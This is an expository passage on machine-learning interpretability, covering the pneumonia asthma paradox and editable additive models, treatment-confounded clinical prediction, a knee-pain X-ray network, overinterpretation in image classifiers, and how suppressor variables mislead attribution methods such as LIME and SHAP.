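The asthma rule came from a program that writes its model as a list of if-then statements. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls asking the project's doctors about it. They considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals probably admitted most of them immediately, sometimes straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

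The project's records came from 78 hospitals and covered only admitted patients. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) pointed out in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that any model trained on these records therefore rests on the assumption that patients who rarely die in hospital would do no worse at home. That assumption was probably false for asthmatics.

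The project's most accurate models were neural networks. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a network had an AUC of 0.86 on one group of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. These figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), where the models predicted severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. The gap between the two models is partly due to an odd result for logistic regression, which scored 0.828 with 1,200 training patients and 0.774 with 1,601. On a second, larger group, the network's advantage was about 0.02.

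The researchers still decided to go ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression. They knew several ways to fix how the network handled asthma, such as retraining it without asthmatics, but they worried because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the network would recommend sending them home too. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight. The researchers hadn't seen the pattern in the network itself. They inferred that it was there because simpler models had learned it from the same data.

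### A model that people can read directly

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the larger group, which had 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died. They trained a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the contribution of one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ gives the contribution of a pair of features. The model had 46 single features and 10 pairs, so a doctor could look through all 56 graphs. On 4,352 held-out patients, it did slightly better than models that are much harder to read:

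| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.858 |

The asthma graph showed the same pattern as before. It plots the number the model adds to an asthmatic patient's score, so it doesn't depend on a surrogate model that could misrepresent the pattern, or on a choice of fill colour or kernel width. Listing a patient's contributions in order of size gives a local explanation, and a doctor who objects to the asthma term in it is objecting to the model itself.

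The graph describes the model exactly, but it is less conclusive about patients. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining would change some of the remaining graphs, because the features are correlated.

The GA2M also exposed patterns that the rule-based model had not revealed, so the researchers of the 1990s had been right to worry about what else the network might contain. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive care was again the reason. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) later analysed the same data in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. After adjusting for the other recorded features, they found that the odds of death were 20% lower with asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower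 with a history of chest pain.

### A prediction that suits an insurer but not a doctor

An invented example shows how the pattern can be both true and dangerous. Suppose that asthmatics with pneumonia die 20% of the time without intensive care and 5% of the time with it, and that 90% of them receive it, regardless of how ill they are. Their overall death rate is then

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

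Suppose also that 11% of other patients die. A model that predicts 6.5% for asthmatics and 11% for everyone else is correct, and it will do well on held-out patients because doctors treated them in the same way. It would also do well at any other hospital with similar habits. But if a hospital reads 6.5% as a low risk and sends 1,000 asthmatics home without intensive care, 200 of them will die instead of 65. (The example exaggerates the real pattern: the odds of death are 44% lower for the invented asthmatics, compared with 20% in the real data.)

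Caruana argues that whether such a model is correct depends on its use. An insurer that wants to know how many customers will survive needs the death rate under the care they will receive, which is 6.5%. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) call this the risk "under current care" in *The risks of risk assessment*. A doctor deciding whether to admit an asthmatic needs to know what would happen without that care. An expert who finds the asthma term absurd has usually read it as describing asthma alone, but it describes asthma together with the treatment asthmatics receive. Even the insurer's prediction is correct only while hospitals keep treating asthmatics this way.

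### How good is the treatment explanation?

In his 2017 account, Caruana says "probably" about the cause, while the 2015 paper states it as fact. Neither source compares the treatment that patients with and without asthma received.

Doctors have seen similar differences in influenza. *Differences between asthmatics and nonasthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection* (Myles et al., 2013) reports that among 1,520 patients in 75 British hospitals, 11.2% of asthmatics died or needed intensive care, compared with 19.8% of the others. *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* notes that these asthmatics were just as likely to have pneumonia on admission and more likely to have severe breathing problems. This is evidence against the possibility that they did better because hospitals admit asthmatics when they are less ill.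 Steroids taken before admission seemed to account for part of the asthmatics' better outcomes.

American data are more compatible with the first reason. Bramley, Skarbinski and colleagues (2013) studied 473 influenza patients in *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection*. Asthmatics needed mechanical ventilation less often (13% against 23%), but fewer of them had pneumonia to begin with (37% against 47%). Influenza in 2009 also differs from pneumonia in the 1980s, when the project's hospitals collected their records. The cause matters because patients treated at home would keep some of their survival advantage if it came from steroids taken beforehand, but would lose it if it came from intensive care.

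Lengerich and colleagues have better evidence for other features because their intensive-care records include treatments. High blood sodium is dangerous, yet patients above 155 units died less often than patients at 145. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes once sodium passed 150. Patients with moderately raised creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, also had a higher risk than those with very high levels, who more often received continuous dialysis. The creatinine pattern became stronger in the most recent data. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that patients with moderate levels might benefit from the treatment that the sickest already receive, but say only prospective studies could establish this. Deleting the odd part of the curve would remove the evidence that led to this suggestion.

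### Editing the model by hand

Because a GA2M adds up separate terms, a person can change one without retraining the rest. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a tool for such edits called GAM Changer and used it with a physician to set the asthma effect to zero in an additive model of the pneumonia data. They call this edit conservative, since asthmatics may well need a higher predicted risk than other patients, and say that further experiments are needed.

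In the invented example, such an edit would change asthma's weight of −0.58, which is the difference between 6.5% and 11% on the model's log-odds scale.

| Asthma weight | Predicted deaths per 1,000 asthmatics | When the prediction is correct |
|---|---|---|
| −0.58, as trained | 65 | Under current care |
| 0, after deletion | 110 | In neither situation |
| +0.70, redrawn | 200 | Without intensive care |

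Deleting the term makes the model safer for deciding whom to admit but worse for the insurer. The model still underestimates the danger of sending asthmatics home by almost half. The correct weight is +0.70, but a real hospital would have trouble estimating it. The hospital could look at asthmatics who did not receive intensive care, but those were probably the patients who seemed least ill, so their death rate would be too low.

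Other features may also carry part of the pattern. The pneumonia records include wheezing, which is common in asthma. Suppose training had split the weight of −0.58 into −0.35 for asthma and −0.23 for wheezing. If someone then deleted the asthma term, the model would still give a wheezing asthmatic a risk of 8.9% instead of 11%. Removing the asthma column before training could make this worse, because the model might then put more of the weight on wheezing. In his slides *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana therefore recommends leaving suspect features in during training, so that the bias collects in terms people can see, and editing those terms afterwards. Even then, an editor still has to check the correlated terms.

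Some surprising patterns are worth keeping. Wang and colleagues worked with a physician on a model of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The physician wanted to smooth out irregularities in the risk from fast breathing. A straight line would also have removed a flat stretch of the curve, where children often breathe fast because of asthma or bronchiolitis and are unlikely to have sepsis. The team chose a smaller correction that kept the flat stretch.

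They were less certain about a fall in predicted pneumonia risk after age 100. The fall might come from having very few patients of that age, or people who live that long might be more resilient. They raised the predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients, because wrongly denying care seemed worse than giving too much. The edit changed two of the 28 affected predictions from correct to incorrect and lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004.

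GAM Changer displays these effects on accuracy as the user works, which can help catch careless edits. But it calculates them from patients who received the usual care, so a correct repair of the asthma term would look like a mistake. Deciding whether to make the edit therefore takes medical judgement, and people's judgements differ. When seven data scientists tried the tool on a loan model, five thought it made sense that applicants with very little debt had lower scores, since they might have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one of them because they thought a model should not penalize people for having no debt.

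### Predicting the risk under a particular treatment

A more ambitious repair is to predict what would happen to a patient with and without the treatment. Simply adding treatment to the model as another feature can give misleading predictions, as van Geloven and colleagues show with a New Zealand model of heart disease. In their example, a woman who takes blood-pressure medication has a predicted five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers her predicted risk to 8%. The drug is unlikely to be harmful. Doctors prescribe it to people who have had high blood pressure, and the model lacks part of that history. Training only on untreated patients has the same problem, because they differ from treated patients in other ways.

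Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the treatment, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patients. Researchers who use ordinary records have to measure and adjust for whatever influenced the doctors' choices. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applied models of this kind to 4 million people in Britain to estimate how preventive treatments would change their risk.

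Sometimes a decision about a patient's treatment makes the outcome of interest impossible to observe. For such patients, Shen (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, asked clinical experts to guess what would have happened and used their guesses in training and evaluation. Models that ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well could still give quite different probabilities for patients whose outcomes couldn't be observed, which an ordinary accuracy test would have missed. Because the experts' expectations are part of the training data, their later agreement with the model is weaker evidence that it is right.

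Monitoring a model's accuracy after a hospital starts using it does not reliably reveal harm either. In the invented asthma example, it would reveal the harm only after patients had died, when 200 deaths were recorded against the 65 predicted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre where monitoring would miss the harm. The centre uses a model to reserve radiotherapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a poor outlook, so they no longer receive radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond best to it. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUC stays the same or rises.

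Retraining can reinforce the error. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a model that gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, in a hospital that reserves an artificial lung for patients with at least a 10% chance. These patients die without the machine, and after retraining on their deaths, the model puts the chance of survival for similar patients at zero. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomly assigning some hospitals or wards to use a model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those in the others. Such trials measure the harm or benefit directly, but they can take years, and by then treatment may have changed enough to make the model outdated.

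## Accurate image models that use signals people do not

The doctors in the pneumonia project could suggest a likely reason for the asthma pattern, but image models can depend on signals that nobody can name. An expert cannot check such a signal against medical knowledge. It may be something real that experts have missed or a shortcut that nobody has recognised yet.

### X-rays and unexplained knee pain

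Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, using signs such as bony growths and a narrowed gap between the bones. The grade matches pain only loosely. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients, and most of this difference remains between patients with the same grade. Earlier research had therefore pointed to causes outside the knee, such as stress. But the scale was developed decades ago in white British populations, so it might miss physical causes of pain in other people.

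Pierson and colleagues tested this possibility in 2021 by training a network to predict knee pain from X-rays. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses their work as a case study because they built the algorithm specifically to remedy a health disparity. The data came from an American study of people with osteoarthritis or at high risk of it. The patients rated the pain in each knee from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The team developed the network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 others.

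The radiologists' readings still played a part in training. The network had to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists had recorded, which the team hoped would guide it towards medically meaningful signs. The loss for each X-ray was

(Y − Ŷ)² + λ Σⱼ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)²

where Y is the patient's pain score, each Cⱼ is one of the radiologists' readings, the hats mark the network's predictions, and λ sets how much the readings count. After training, the network received only the X-ray.

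The team then compared Black patients with other patients whose knee problems were equally severe, first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's prediction.

| Measure of severity | Remaining racial gap in pain score | Share of the gap explained (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% (3% to 16%) |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% (33% to 56%) |

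The network's predictions also explained more of the gaps in pain by income (32% against 16%) and education (30% against 8%) than the grade did. But they predicted any one person's pain poorly, accounting for 16% of the variation between knees, compared with 10% for the grade.

The network must have used more than the signs that radiologists already record, so giving those signs different weights cannot fully explain the improvement. The signs accounted for 73% of the variation in its predictions, but when the team adjusted for them, the link between the predictions and pain was as strong as before.

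The network might also have learned to recognise race or poverty from the X-ray and predicted more pain accordingly. After adjusting for race, income and education, the team found that its predictions still tracked pain. So the network can't be recognising only a patient's group, but part of the 43% could still come from recognising race. In a more informative experiment, the team retrained the network without any Black patients, so it couldn't learn that Black patients report more pain. It still reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on the same number of patients, but from a mix of races, reduced the gap 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. The team credits the more diverse training data for this improvement, but it could also arise if those networks had partly learned to recognise race.

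The researchers could not find out which features of the knee the network was using. They covered small regions of the X-ray one at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. The heat map was brightest around the joint space, where a radiologist would expect, but it did not show what the network was detecting there. The conflict here was between the network's prediction and the grade, and the evidence suggests that the grade was incomplete.

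### Confident predictions from a twentieth of the pixels

The network's heat map for the knee at least marked a sensible place, but in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found explanations that made no sense to people. They studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, ships and birds. For each photograph, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least, until 5% of the pixels were left. The remaining pixels looked like scattered dots.

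They tested three types of network on these dots, and on dots chosen at random. They also trained new networks on the dots alone. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and guessing would get 10%.

| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pictures | Full pictures | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Full pictures | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Full pictures | Random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
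| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

Four people who tried to classify the selected dots from 100 photographs got 19.2% right on average.

The second row is not very surprising, because the procedure searches for pixels that keep the network confident. Carter and colleagues rely more on the fourth row. They reason that if the dots had worked only because of a quirk in one trained network, a new network could not have learned from them and then recognised dots from unfamiliar photographs. They conclude that the dots are valid evidence within the benchmark, in that the dots predict the label in both its training and test pictures.

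That conclusion is probably too strong. The first network chose which pixels to keep even in the test pictures, and it chose them to support its own answer. If it tended to keep pixels near the top for airplanes and near the bottom for ships, a new network could infer the answer from the pixels' positions, whatever their colours, much as the number of commas encodes the answer in Jacovi and Goldberg's Trojan explanations. Networks trained on full pictures also classified each other's selections poorly. One ResNet18 classified its own selections with 94.8% accuracy, but another ResNet18 got only 25.8% of them right. No network chose the pixels in the last row of the table, so its accuracy of just over 50% shows that a few scattered pixels do carry information about the class, though less than the selected pixels suggest.

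On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a version of Inception needed only about 9% of a picture's pixels on average to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels were near the picture's edges. For a pizza, they were on the plate and table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. Although these pixels were sufficient on their own, they may not have determined the network's answer to the full picture. The picture could contain other sufficient sets of pixels, including some on the pizza. On CIFAR-10, two versions of the search found sufficient pixels in different places.

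Carter and colleagues conclude that if a model relies on pixels that look meaningless, a faithful explanation has to look meaningless too, and a method designed to produce sensible-looking explanations would mislead its users. They also found signs that relying on such pixels does harm. The networks needed fewer pixels to make a confident prediction on images they misclassified than on images they classified correctly. Randomly deleting a fifth of the pixels during training and testing lowered one network's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 92.5% to 91.0%, but raised it from 69.4% to 75.5% on pictures degraded by noise, blur and similar faults. The deletions may have made it harder for the network to rely on fragile patterns.

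### Agreement between human and network importance maps

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, examined whether more accurate networks are less like people by comparing 84 networks with people on ImageNet photographs. The human data came from ClickMe, an online game in which a player reveals the parts of a photograph that seem most important while a network tries to recognise the object. The researchers averaged many players' choices to get a human importance map, and used the input gradient as each network's map. They measured how similarly the two maps ranked the pixels and divided the result by 0.66, the agreement between two groups of people. A score of 100% therefore means that a network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

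DenseNet121 agreed with people most, scoring 38%. Among more accurate networks, agreement fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate, ConvNext, labelled 85.8% of photographs correctly but scored 22% for agreement, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. People concentrated on animals' faces and the useful parts of objects, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks used more of the surroundings. A single average map, which mostly marked the centre of the picture, agreed with people better than half of the networks did.

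The players' partner was a network, so their choices may partly reflect what helped it. But the same trend appeared on 200 photographs from a similar game between two people. The input gradient is also a crude explanation, so some of the disagreement may come from the method. A third experiment did not use the networks' gradients. People and networks had to decide whether a partly hidden photograph showed an animal, and the more accurate networks again differed more from people in how much of the photograph they needed to see.

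Fel and colleagues consider it equally likely that the trend arises because the best networks have become better than people at the task or because they exploit shortcuts in ImageNet. They then trained four networks to match the human maps as well as the labels. For one of them, a vision transformer, agreement with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and accuracy improved by 4%. Such training can improve only the maps, but this network's decisions on partly hidden photographs also became more like people's, although it had not trained on that task. So at least some networks can do well on ImageNet without moving further from human strategies.

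Later work found the same trend, though the highest agreement was better than before. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) reports that a ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to its input captured about 50% of the variation in the human maps. Agreement dropped sharply in more accurate models, which used background textures, whole-image statistics and even labels.

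The newest follow-up, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people can understand the features a network uses. The researchers extracted thousands of features from six vision transformers. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, with heat maps, and then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. On a scale where chance is 50, the features of a network trained on labelled pictures scored 86, while those of four general-purpose networks of similar size, including CLIP and two versions of DINO, scored between 71 and 80. One possible reason is that general-purpose networks develop "superhuman" features, which work well but mean little to people.

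Colin and colleagues conclude that a network's accuracy is unrelated to how well people understand its features. But with only six networks, a correlation had to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant, so the −0.48 they found for ImageNet accuracy leaves the question open. Networks that relied on the same parts of an image as people did not have noticeably more understandable features, which is a reason for caution when interpreting heat maps. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the network on which their clicks were least accurate.

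### Sorting explanations by plausibility

An explanation can name concepts instead of marking places in a picture, which makes it easier to judge. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest sets of concepts that were enough to preserve a network's answer, or whose removal was enough to change it. They removed a concept by erasing its direction from the network's internal activity. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judge whether each concept was relevant to the class. They called an explanation fully plausible if the concepts it required to be present were relevant and those it required to be absent were not, fully implausible if the reverse was true, and partially plausible otherwise.

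The proportions appear in charts, without percentages. Plausible explanations generally outnumbered implausible ones, but a substantial share were only partially plausible. One common explanation for photographs of ships combined "boat", "sea" and "wreck" with "sausage". For satellite pictures of annual crops, two of the most common explanations were "fairy" and "coal".

The direction called "sausage" may correspond to a visual property that has no name in the vocabulary, rather than to sausages. Canizales and colleagues took the directions for their concepts from CLIP's text encoder and used a linear formula to translate them for the other networks. VGG19 had the least plausible explanations, and the researchers suggest this may be because the translation worked worst for that network. An implausible concept can therefore come from a shortcut, an unfamiliar but useful feature, or a bad translation.

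### Telling a discovery from a shortcut

When neither the explanation nor an expert can identify a signal, the evidence for it has to come from its effects. The knee-pain study is a good example because it used several tests that each ruled out different kinds of shortcut.

In its first test, the team trained the network on patients from four of the study's five clinical sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, the network's predictions explained 31% of the racial gap at the unfamiliar site, compared with 7% for the grade. A quirk of one site's equipment could not produce this result, but a quirk shared by all five could, since they followed the same study procedures. The COVID-19 audit raised the same concern about shortcuts that survive external tests. The team says that the network still needs testing on independent populations.

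Changing a suspected signal is a more direct test, but researchers must first have a particular signal in mind. The knee researchers had no such feature to edit, so they adjusted statistically for other things that might show in an X-ray or differ between patients, including body mass index, age, sex, past injuries and recruitment site. The link between the network's predictions and pain fell from 0.94 to 0.77, so most of it remained. Together, these factors explained 32% of the variation in the predictions.

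Even when researchers suspect that a model uses a particular signal, the result of editing that signal out of a picture can be hard to interpret. Canizales and colleagues used an image generator to remove concepts such as the sea and freight from pictures of ships. Across all the classes they edited, the networks still classified 96% of the pictures correctly, although erasing the same concepts inside the networks had changed their answers. The concepts were still present in the networks' internal activity after the pictures were edited, and the researchers suggest that the networks infer them from the rest of the picture. A network that answers "ship" without any visible water is not relying on the water alone, even if its explanation suggests that it is. When an edit does change the answer, it shows that the model depends on the signal, but not that it shouldn't, since removing a tumour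 from a scan would change a good model's answer too.

A third test is whether the signal predicts something that the model did not learn to predict. A hospital tag that happens to accompany today's diagnosis should not predict how a patient's knee will change. In the knee study, patients whose X-rays the network scored as one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times higher odds of severe pain at later visits, even after adjusting for their pain at the start. Their grades also tended to worsen slightly more. These results support a real signal in the knee, but they are not fully independent of the training, because the network had learned to predict earlier values of both pain and grades. A lasting influence such as body weight might also predict both.

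This third test is harder to apply to photographs of objects. A picture belongs in the "pizza" class because people call the object a pizza, and usually no later event could prove them wrong. A network might use fine differences between dog breeds that most people miss, but when it identifies a traffic light from a patch of sky, the patch reveals nothing new about traffic lights. Discoveries are more possible with pain and disease, because a knee can contain damage that radiologists don't know how to look for.

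### Whether to reject what nobody understands

Carter and colleagues favour models that rely only on inputs people can understand. They reason that a pattern can hold throughout a benchmark but fail on pictures from another source, and nobody can anticipate the failure without knowing what the pattern is. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s had a similar worry when they rejected their neural network. An expert who accepts an unexplained signal also can't tell when a particular patient is an exception to it.

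The knee study is the best argument against limiting models to signals that radiologists already recognise, since that rule would have prevented its finding. Rejecting the network would leave decisions to the radiologists' grade, which is well understood but explains only 9% of the racial gap in pain. Patients with higher grades are more likely to receive knee replacements. The team estimated that replacing the grade with the network's measure of severity would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery from 11% to 22%.

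Training a network to agree with human maps, as Fel and colleagues did, might make the choice unnecessary for everyday photographs. The same training is riskier for knee images, because the radiologists' maps might leave out the same signs that their grade leaves out.

It seems reasonable to let experts use a signal they don't understand if they demand stronger evidence of its effects. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, but they could see whether it relieved pain. Equivalent evidence for the knee network would show whether surgery helps patients whom the network rates as severe but the grade does not. The team had no way to measure this, and proposed showing clinicians the network's score and heat map to aid their judgement. The number of knees rated severe was the same under both measures, so using the network would also move some patients out of that group.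 If the network's signal were a shortcut, those patients might miss an operation that would have helped them.

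## Why irrelevant inputs can receive importance

When an explanation gives weight to an input that looks irrelevant, an expert may suspect a shortcut or, as with the knee X-rays, a signal that experts have missed. Another possibility is that the input really is irrelevant, but an accurate model needs it to correct for noise in another input. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. It can make an explanation look absurd when nothing is wrong with the model, the data or the explanation method.

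### Subtracting the noise

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show this with a classifier that has only two inputs. It has to decide whether the class z is +1 or −1, which are equally common. The inputs are

X₁ = z + η₁

X₂ = η₂

where η₁ and η₂ are random noise with a mean of zero and a normal distribution (a bell curve). X₁ contains the class, blurred by noise. X₂ contains only noise and has the same distribution in both classes, so anyone who saw X₂ alone could only guess. The two noises are related, however, as they might be if two sensors picked up interference from the same power line.

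Suppose the noise in X₁ has a variance of 0.8, the noise in X₂ has a variance of 0.5, and the correlation between them is 0.8. A high X₂ then suggests that noise has pushed X₁ up too, and a classifier can subtract the likely amount. It calculates the score

X₁ − k·X₂ = z + (η₁ − k·η₂)

and answers +1 if the score is positive. The subtraction leaves z untouched because X₂ contains none of it. The best k is therefore the one that makes the remaining noise smallest. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two noises and c is their correlation, the remaining noise has a variance of

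s₁² − 2k·c·s₁·s₂ + k²·s₂²

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to k is zero, at k = c·s₁/s₂. The weight on X₂ should therefore be −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight on X₁. Here k is 0.8 × 0.894 / 0.707, or about 1.01. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the classifier's answers, so Haufe and colleagues scale them to make their squares add up to 1, which gives about 0.70 for X₁ and −0.71 for X₂.

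At the best k, the variance of the remaining noise is s₁²(1 − c²) = 0.288, down from 0.8. The classifier makes a mistake only when this noise pushes the score to the wrong side of zero. It is right about 87% of the time with X₁ alone and about 97% with both inputs, so adding X₂ removes roughly three-quarters of the errors even though X₂ is independent of the class. No other classifier could do better on this data, so the weight on X₂ is not a flaw that better training would correct.

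The suppressor can even have a much larger weight than the other input. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a case with variances of 1 and 0.15 and a correlation of −0.8, where the weight on the suppressor, X₂, is about twice the weight on X₁. Looking only at the highest-ranked inputs would therefore not exclude suppressors.

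### Age and blood pressure

Haufe and colleagues give a medical illustration. Imagine a disease that affects blood pressure but is equally common at every age. Blood pressure also rises with age in healthy people, so a model has to allow for a patient's age to interpret a reading. With invented numbers, two patients might look like this:

| Patient's age | Blood pressure | Usual at that age | Difference |
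|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 140 | 120 | +20 |
| 70 | 140 | 140 | 0 |

If two patients have the same blood pressure, a good model gives the younger one the higher risk. Its explanation for the older patient lists blood pressure as evidence for the disease and age as evidence against it. A doctor who knows that the disease is equally common at 40 and 70 would object to the age term. But without age as an input, the model would raise false alarms about healthy older people and miss some younger people who are ill.

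Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, describe a similar case with a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women. A clinician who saw that the model used the patient's sex might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease. The same ambiguity is more awkward in hiring. According to Haufe and colleagues, a model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be treating it as information about future performance or correcting another input for the influence of sex, and the weight alone doesn't show which.

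Age helps predict the imagined disease only when the model also has a blood-pressure reading, whereas asthma predicted survival by itself in the pneumonia records.

### Why LIME and SHAP give weight to a suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues mathematically derived the explanations that about a dozen methods would give for the two-input classifier. Most of the methods gave X₂ some importance.

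The input gradient of a linear model is its weights, so it gives −0.71 for X₂. LIME fits a linear surrogate and, because the model is already linear, recovers weights in the same proportion. SHAP, in its usual form, multiplies each weight by the difference between the input's value and its average. If X₁ is 0.6 and X₂ is 1.2, SHAP gives 0.42 to X₁ and −0.85 to X₂. These add up to −0.43, and the classifier outputs −1.

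That answer depends on X₂. Given X₁ alone, the probability of class +1 would be 82%. But an X₂ of 1.2 suggests that noise has raised X₁ by about 1.21, which is more than the entire value of X₁, so the probability of +1 given both inputs is only 1.4%. An explanation that left out X₂ could not account for this prediction.

Methods that remove or shuffle inputs also assign importance to the suppressor. Removing X₂ lowers the classifier's accuracy from 97% to 87%. Shuffling the values of X₂ among the examples lowers it even more, to 81%, because the classifier then subtracts noise unrelated to the noise in X₁. Many faithfulness tests remove or shuffle inputs in the same way, so they would count the importance of X₂ as correct. For counterfactual explanations, Wilming and colleagues found that the smallest change that reverses the answer always involves X₂ when the two noises correlate.

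A few methods gave X₂ exactly zero. These methods take account of how the inputs vary together in the data. One of them, Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, meaning how much the two rise and fall together. For X₂ and the score X₁ − k·X₂, this is

c·s₁·s₂ − k·s₂² = c·s₁·s₂ − (c·s₁/s₂)·s₂² = 0

X₁ adds some of the shared noise to the score, and the classifier's subtraction removes all of that noise. The final score is therefore unrelated to X₂, even though the classifier used X₂ to calculate it.

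### Does the model use the irrelevant input?

Haufe and colleagues conclude that experts can't use importance scores in any straightforward way to approve or reject a model. Ribeiro and colleagues had hoped experts could do this, and gave the example of a doctor who sees which symptoms led a model to diagnose flu. Haufe and colleagues argue that this use requires every input that receives importance to be statistically associated with the answer, a condition they call the statistical association property. LIME, SHAP and most of their competitors violate this condition whenever a model uses a suppressor. Models that people can read directly, including additive models like the one for pneumonia, have the same problem, because a person can read a suppressor's weight correctly and still misunderstand its role.

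One could reply that the classifier does use X₂, so a faithful explanation should report it. Wilming, Budding and colleagues, who are collaborators of Haufe, distinguish the inputs that influence the model, X₁ and X₂, from the only input related to the answer, X₁. LIME is designed to find the inputs that influence the model. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods share this aim, but argue that finding these inputs is not enough to check a model, make discoveries or choose a treatment.

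Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, offer a more detailed way to describe the disagreement. They define several senses in which an input can be irrelevant and show that an input can be irrelevant in one sense but not in another. Their definitions give these answers for the two-input example:

| Sense of relevance | Question | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Does the model's output change if only this input changes? | Yes | Yes |
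| Marginal | Does the input carry information about the class by itself? | Yes | No |
| Conditional | Does it carry information once the other input is known? | Yes | Yes |
| Risk-based | Does the lowest achievable error rise without it? | Yes | Yes |
| Causal | Would changing it in the world change the class? | No | No |

An expert who calls an input irrelevant usually means that the answer in the second or last row is "no". When LIME scores that input as important, the score concerns the first row, so both claims can be true. No single score can settle all the rows. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) likewise notes that neither marginal nor conditional association implies the other, and that no importance score can reveal both at once.

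In the first row, "if only this input changes" describes an edit to a record, which usually doesn't correspond to an event in the world. If someone changes the older patient's recorded age from 70 to 40 and leaves the blood pressure at 140, the predicted risk goes up. But when a healthy person actually ages from 40 to 70, blood pressure rises as well, so the prediction stays about the same even though the model depends on the recorded age. Haufe and colleagues use a case like this to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

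Their warning seems right about one common inference, that a model should be rejected if it uses an irrelevant input. An expert who followed this rule would choose the 87% classifier over the 97% one. Importance scores can still help experts, because a surprising score can prompt a check of the data. By themselves, the word "Posting" predicted atheism and the planted hospital tag predicted pre-puberty, but age does not predict the imagined disease. An analyst can find this out by counting cases at each age. The result may be less clear in practice, since Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the answer.

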